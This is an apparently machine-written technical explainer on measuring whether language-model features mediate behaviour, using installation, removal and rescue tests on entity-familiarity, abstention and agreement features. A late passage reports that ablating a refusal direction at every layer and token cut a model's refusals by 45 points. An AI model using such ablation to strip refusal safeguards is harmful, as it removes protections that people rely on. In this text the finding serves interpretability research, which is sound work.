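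Adjusting for a consequence can be legitimate if the aim is to estimate the effect that does not pass through it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this by estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) makes a similar adjustment after an ablation in a Gemma model. The ablation lowered a language model's ratings of the answers' cognitive empathy by 0.40, but with length and prompt held fixed, the drop was only 0.13 and not significant. The rater tended to score longer answers higher. A separate classifier without that tendency still gave lower scores after the ablation, which is better evidence of a real change because it doesn't depend on the adjustment. Before adjusting for length, the company could likewise check whether its grader marks long answers differently.

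When testing the effect of wording, suitable covariates are those settled before anyone chose the wording, such as the customer's question and the dataset it came from. The activations of other features are unsuitable because the model computes them from the text, and legal wording may affect failure through them. When testing the candidate feature itself, features in later layers are also unsuitable because a change in the candidate may change them.

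## Testing whether the text property acts through the feature

Suppose that plain wording lowers the failure rate, and that ablating the legal-wording feature lowers it too. These two results don't show that legal wording causes failures through the feature. Legal wording might cause failures by some other route, and the feature might cause them for reasons that have little to do with wording.

To test whether a text property acts through a feature, the experimenter changes the wording, holds the feature at the value it had before the change, and measures how much of the effect remains. This combines a prompt edit with a feature intervention. A prompt edit alone measures the effect of changing the text by every route through the model, while a feature intervention alone measures the effect of changing one feature, possibly by more than any change in the text would.

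### Installation and removal

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, define two such tests on matched prompts. For each request, let Z_1 be the feature's value on the legal version and Z_0 its value on the plain version. Let Y(t, z) be the failure rate on version t, where t is 1 for legal and 0 for plain, with the feature set to z. *Installation* copies Z_1 into the plain version, and *removal* copies Z_0 into the legal version. As shares of the whole effect of wording, they are

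installation share = [Y(0, Z_1) − Y(0, Z_0)] / [Y(1, Z_1) − Y(0, Z_0)]

removal share = [Y(1, Z_1) − Y(1, Z_0)] / [Y(1, Z_1) − Y(0, Z_0)]

Y(1, Z_1) and Y(0, Z_0) are just the failure rates of the unedited model, because there the feature already has its own value.

Take an invented model that fails on 40% of requests in legal wording and on 10% of the same requests in plain wording:

| | Feature at its plain-version value | Feature at its legal-version value |
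|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10% | 13% |
| Legal text | 34% | 40% |

Legal wording raises the failure rate by 30 points, from 10% on plain requests to 40% on legal ones. Removal, which holds the feature at its plain-version value, lowers the rate on legal requests by 6 points, or 0.20 of the effect. Installation raises the rate on plain requests by 3 points, or 0.10 of the effect. Legal wording still adds 24 points under removal, so most of its effect does not go through the feature.

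Detecting differences this small requires many pairs. Under the formula for paired tests, the removal effect would require about 216 pairs if 8% of requests improved and 2% got worse. The installation effect would require about 434 if 4% got worse and 1% improved, which is slightly more than the confirmation set contains. The shares also need confidence intervals. Because their denominator is uncertain too, the experimenter should resample whole pairs and recompute both the numerator and denominator each time.

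### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians study this kind of question using *mediation analysis*. The wording is the treatment, and the feature is a possible *mediator*, something the treatment changes that in turn affects the outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery if patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change if they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

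In the wording example, the direct effect is 34% − 10% = 24 points. The indirect effect is the installation effect, 13% − 10% = 3 points. These add up to 27, and the other 3 points are an interaction:

Y(1, Z_1) − Y(0, Z_1) − Y(1, Z_0) + Y(0, Z_0) = 40 − 13 − 34 + 10 = 3

The interaction measures how much more the feature raises failures in legal text than in plain text. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that removal includes this term and installation does not. Removal therefore gives 3 + 3 = 6 points, and the total effect is 3 + 24 + 3 = 30 points.

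Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the 6 points the natural indirect effect, but Pearl uses that name for the 3 points. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces Pearl's direct effect to earlier work by Robins and Greenland, who called it "pure". They also defined a "total indirect effect", which corresponds to removal. Because these names vary, it is safer to speak of installation and removal and to report all four failure rates.

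An interaction can account for the entire effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. Similarly, if a model fails only when the feature is active and the text is also legal in some other respect, the installation share is 0 and the removal share is 1.

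In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the direct effect, they made this change while holding a neuron at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and copied in the neuron's "man" value. For gender edits like this one, the two effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is not linear.

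Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this by noting that some of these prompts differed by a single pronoun. They show that the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the component, the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, and a measure of how curved the rest of the model's computation is, so small edits produce small interactions. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of installing them and by the effect of removing them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed in one word. On name completion, where the second prompt had three new names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. One head that helps write the right name raised the model's preference for that name by 2.58 logits when installed, but lowered it by only 0.29 when removed.

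Rewriting a contract in plain language changes far more than one word, so the company should expect installation and removal to differ. Measuring failures as all or nothing also creates interactions. Suppose the model fails when an internal score exceeds 5, the feature adds 2 to the score, and the other effects of legal wording add 4. Neither causes a failure alone, so the whole effect on failures is an interaction, even though the contributions to the score add up. Also recording the log-odds of the right answer, where the task allows it, would show the smaller contributions.

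### Downstream rescue

Removal can miss a feature that the model uses if other components carry the same information. Che and Li's third test, *downstream rescue*, can sometimes find it. The experimenter first makes an edit U in an earlier layer of the run on the legal text, chosen so that it changes both the feature and the failure rate. The experimenter then restores the feature to its natural value in the later layer, with the earlier edit still in place. If Y_U is the failure rate after the earlier edit and Y_UR the rate after restoring the feature as well, then

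rescue share = (Y_UR − Y_U) / (Y(1, Z_1) − Y_U)

For example, ablating early features for contract vocabulary might lower the failure rate from 40% to 25%. If restoring the legal-wording feature then raises the rate to 28%, the rescue share is 3/15, or 0.20.

If either of two features is enough to cause the failure, removing one doesn't stop it, but restoring one after silencing both brings it back. If the failure needs both features, removing one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Che and Li therefore measure how much the model uses a feature by the larger of the two shares, one from removal and one from restoration.

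Both shares should still appear in the results, because the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high. Rescue is also more similar to installation than this use of it suggests. Both add a value, rescue to a damaged run and installation to a plain prompt, so a direction that can push the model toward failure by an unusual route may pass both tests. Removal avoids this problem, but like any ablation, it can lower failures by damaging the model.

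### Obtaining the matched value

The experimenter can reuse the pairs from the prompt-edit test, but a legal request and its plain version rarely have the same number of tokens. This matters little for removal if the feature is inactive on the plain version, because removal is then the ablation described earlier, which sets the feature to zero on every token. Installation requires a rule, stated in the written plan, for which tokens receive which values. The experimenter could match the two versions clause by clause, or edit only a token they share, such as the last token of the request.

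Two control runs help interpret the result. The first copies the whole activation vector from the paired prompt, which tests whether this site carries the effect. If the failure rate doesn't change, a null result for one feature there is weak evidence about that feature. The second copies only the part that the SAE reconstructs and leaves the reconstruction error as it was. If this recovers the effect but copying the single feature doesn't, other features probably carry it. If only the full copy recovers the effect, the information is probably in the reconstruction error.

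Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a similar division on GPT-2's name-completion task. To test sufficiency, they replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads with the SAE's reconstructions of them. To test necessity, they replaced the same outputs with their average plus the reconstruction error, which removes only what the SAE had captured.

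### Features for known and unknown entities

The best-developed example is about whether a model declines to answer questions about things it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that fired on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, and ranked each feature by how well it separated the two on the entity type where it did worst. The best unknown-entity feature fired on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

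They steered the chat version of the 2B model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature made it refuse nearly all of them. As a comparison, they steered ten random features at the same layer and strength. Raising the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one case the model gave a made-up answer about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity feature may act through certain attention heads that extract facts from the tokens of a name, since raising it made these heads attend to the name less.

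Ferrando and colleagues also tested removal by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction. But they used random features as a control only for steering, not for this change to the weights, and the change also removes whatever the model writes along that direction when the SAE feature is inactive.

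The steering strength was about twice the length of the activation vectors. According to the formula in the steering section, adding a vector of that length lowers the cosine between the old and new activation vectors to about 0.45. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the directions are "causally relevant" to refusal, and their evidence supports that. Che and Li examined the separate question of whether the values the feature takes on ordinary questions also affect refusal.

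### Natural values against extreme ones

Che and Li first repeated the original tests. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown with a score of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with a score of 0.745. They then tested steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. A language model graded the answers, counting it as abstention when the model gave no real answer because it said it didn't know, couldn't say or doubted that the entity existed. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%. The original study's text-matching rule would have given 92% on the same steered answers, 13 points higher.

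They then set the feature to chosen values on 400 new questions, changing only the last token of the entity's name:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median about 5, maximum about 32) | 37.0% | |
| About 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| About 118, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% | +12 points |

The 95% interval for the natural value's effect runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so a large effect at this token is unlikely. The extreme value added 10.5 points more than the natural one (interval 6.4 to 14.6). Its effect was still much smaller than that of the original steering, which added 46 points by changing every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but much of the original effect apparently depends on steering the later tokens too.

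To check that edits of natural size can work, Che and Li took a different direction, one for refusing an instruction, and set it to its average value on prompts that the model refuses. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts.

Another experiment combined a prompt edit with a feature intervention. The same video game can appear in a question as "Battlefield Play4Free" or as "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name instead of the rare one raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the known-entity feature's value. Copying the full activation vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

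So this feature carries almost none of the name's effect, although the site as a whole carries nearly all of it. The original interpretation could still be right, because the full vector also encodes which game the question is about, and the model needs that to recall the game's genre. A feature that only marks a name as familiar could not supply this information, even if the model used the feature to decide whether to answer.

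Che and Li tested abstention by matching 148 known entities with unknown ones in the same type of question. The model abstained on 30.4% of the known entities and 58.1% of the unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value reproduced 12% of this difference, and removing it eliminated 7%. For the known-entity feature, which works in the opposite direction, the corresponding shares were 5% and 20%.

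The estimates are small, as Che and Li say, but the intervals are wide, and all four include zero. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature reaches 0.34, and the one for removing the known-entity feature reaches 0.39. The data are compatible with either feature having no effect or accounting for about a third of the difference. They rule out the unknown-entity feature accounting for most of the difference at this one token.

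### When installation and removal disagree

Che and Li also tested a set of features that they expected to pass. Marks and colleagues had identified SAE features in Pythia-70M that help the model match a verb to its subject, as in "The nurse is" and "The nurses are". Che and Li copied the values of 147 of these features, across six layers, between the singular and plural prompts in each of 232 pairs. They chose new nouns for these prompts because the released test examples used the same nouns as the examples used to identify the features.

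They also tested a *familiarity direction*, the difference between the average activations on unknown and known entities, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. Because this direction isn't an SAE feature, testing it can show whether the weak results come from how the SAE divides up the activations.

| Representation | Natural difference | Installation share | Removal share | Rescue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
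| Agreement features, Pythia | 7.32 logits | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 44.8 points | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 27.7 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The agreement features pass all three tests. Che and Li also set random features to class averages, using sets of the same size with similar firing rates. This changed the preference by only 0.28 to 0.65 logits, so the size of the set doesn't explain the result. Still, this was an easy case. The prompts were two tokens long and the edits were on the noun, so the effect could hardly bypass that token. A set of 147 features in six layers is also far more likely to carry the whole effect than a single feature in one layer. And a difference in logits reflects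 small contributions that may never change whether a model abstains.

In Llama, installing the direction's value raised abstention on known entities from 30% to 70%, close to the 74.8% for unknown ones. Removing it from the unknown ones lowered abstention only to 71.8%. By the mediation formula, the interaction is −37 points. The direction's value alone raises abstention almost to the rate for unknown entities, and so does everything else about an unknown name. Redundant causes would produce this result, but so would installation that worked by a route the model doesn't normally use. Removing the direction together with suspected backups would help to distinguish these explanations.

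Gemma shows the opposite pattern. Installing the direction raised abstention from 30.4% to 37.8%, while removing it lowered abstention from 58.1% to 41.2%, an interaction of about +9 points. The direction seems to matter mainly in combination with other information about the entity. That information may still have been missing after the earlier edit, which could explain why restoring the direction brought back only 2 of the 22 abstentions the edit had stopped.

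In Gemma, the direction did better than the single SAE feature on both tests, so some of the weakness is probably due to the feature rather than the idea of familiarity. Installation alone would suggest that the Llama direction succeeded and the Gemma direction nearly failed, while removal alone would suggest the reverse.

### How and where the value goes in

Even for the same feature and the same value, the result depends on how the experimenter writes the value into the model. Because feature directions overlap, the encoder doesn't return exactly the requested values after an edit along several of them. Che and Li's alternative is to search for a change to the activation vector that makes the encoder return the requested values to within 0.001. For the agreement features, this more exact method gave these shares:

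| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the change along the features' directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Match the encoder's values | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The feature values matched more closely but the behaviour matched less closely, except on removal, where the two methods hardly differ. This is probably because later layers take the activation vector as input, not the encoder's output, and the two methods change that vector in different ways. A coarser measure would not have shown this, because both methods made the model rank the right verb form above the wrong one in about 99% of pairs.

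The same issue arises with a single feature. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity feature's direction raises its activation, as computed by the encoder, by only about 0.28. Che and Li therefore added about 3.5 units for every unit of change they wanted. The simpler edit formula from the first section would have moved the activations less than a third as far, so their weak result at natural values is unlikely to come from too small an edit. Experimenters should state which method they used and report the encoder's value after the edit.

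The choice of tokens and layers can matter even more. On 100 prompts that the model had refused, Che and Li cut refusals by 5 points when they set the refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, and by 45 points when they ablated it at every layer and token. A low removal share at one site therefore doesn't rule out that the model relies heavily on the same direction elsewhere. This may also explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large drop in refusals after removing the unknown-entity direction from all the weights, while Che and Li found little effect at a single token. Nobody has run both tests on the same questions with random directions as a control for each.

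The company could first remove the legal-wording feature at the site named in its written plan, then repeat the removal across more layers and tokens, editing control features in the same places. Each additional edit makes the combined activations less likely to resemble any the model would produce on its own. A high installation share at a single site has a similar weakness, because the whole vector may be unnatural even if each feature value is natural. The effect could therefore still come from a normally inactive pathway like the one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Che and Li point out that this illusion arose in a different part of the model from the residual stream, which makes it less likely in their tests but doesn't rule it out.

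When several features seem to share the effect, the company should install or remove them together, because their separate effects may not sum to their combined effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 attention heads known to handle GPT-2's name completion with outputs from a different prompt. This lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

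### Four combinations of results

Often the company will have run only a prompt edit and an ablation, and not yet installation or rescue. In the table below, a test "works" if it lowers failures by at least the predicted amount compared with its control, which is a paraphrase for the prompt edit and ablating equally active features for the ablation. It "fails" if the interval excludes an effect of that size. If the result is not significant but the interval still includes an effect of that size, the test has neither worked nor failed and needs more prompts.

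| Prompt edit | Feature intervention | Likely readings | Next test | Use it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property acts partly through the feature, or each causes failures separately | Installation and removal on matched pairs | Repair through the feature, if other tasks don't suffer; also a prompt rule |
| Works | Fails | The property acts by another route, other features carry the same signal, or the site is wrong | Copy the full activation, then ablate related features together and at earlier layers | Prompt rule, with the feature as a warning signal |
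| Fails | Works | The label is wrong, the edit did not move the feature, or the intervention has side effects | Measure the feature on both versions and find an edit that moves it | Repair, provisionally; no prompt rule |
| Fails | Fails | A confounder explains the association, or the feature matters only at other sites | Compare prompts matched on likely confounders | Warning signal if the association holds on new prompts, otherwise none |

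If both tests work, the shares help the company choose a remedy. In the invented example, rewriting requests in plain language would lower the failure rate from 40% to 10%, while setting the feature to its plain-version value would lower it only to 34%. The company might still prefer the feature intervention if customers' wording has to stay as it is, but most of the failures would remain.

With GPT-2's "keys" prompts, editing the prompt works but intervening on the feature doesn't. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about invented places, such as Norlandia, and about matched real ones. One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not make the model decline more often. A developer could still use such a feature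 to send a question to a second check, or to trigger a plain-language rewrite of a legal request. But its accuracy needs testing on harder cases, because many of the invented names sound made up.

If only the feature intervention works, the company can repair failures without knowing which requests cause them. This is risky because the company can't predict where the repair will do harm. If the rewording left the feature's activation unchanged, the best way to find a new label is to examine the failed requests that activate the feature most strongly.

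If neither works, the association may still be useful for prediction. A feature that fires mostly on long requests could flag likely failures even if the model never uses it. But the warning depends on the feature continuing to fire mostly on long requests, so the company would have to recheck it whenever its customers, its prompts or the model changed.
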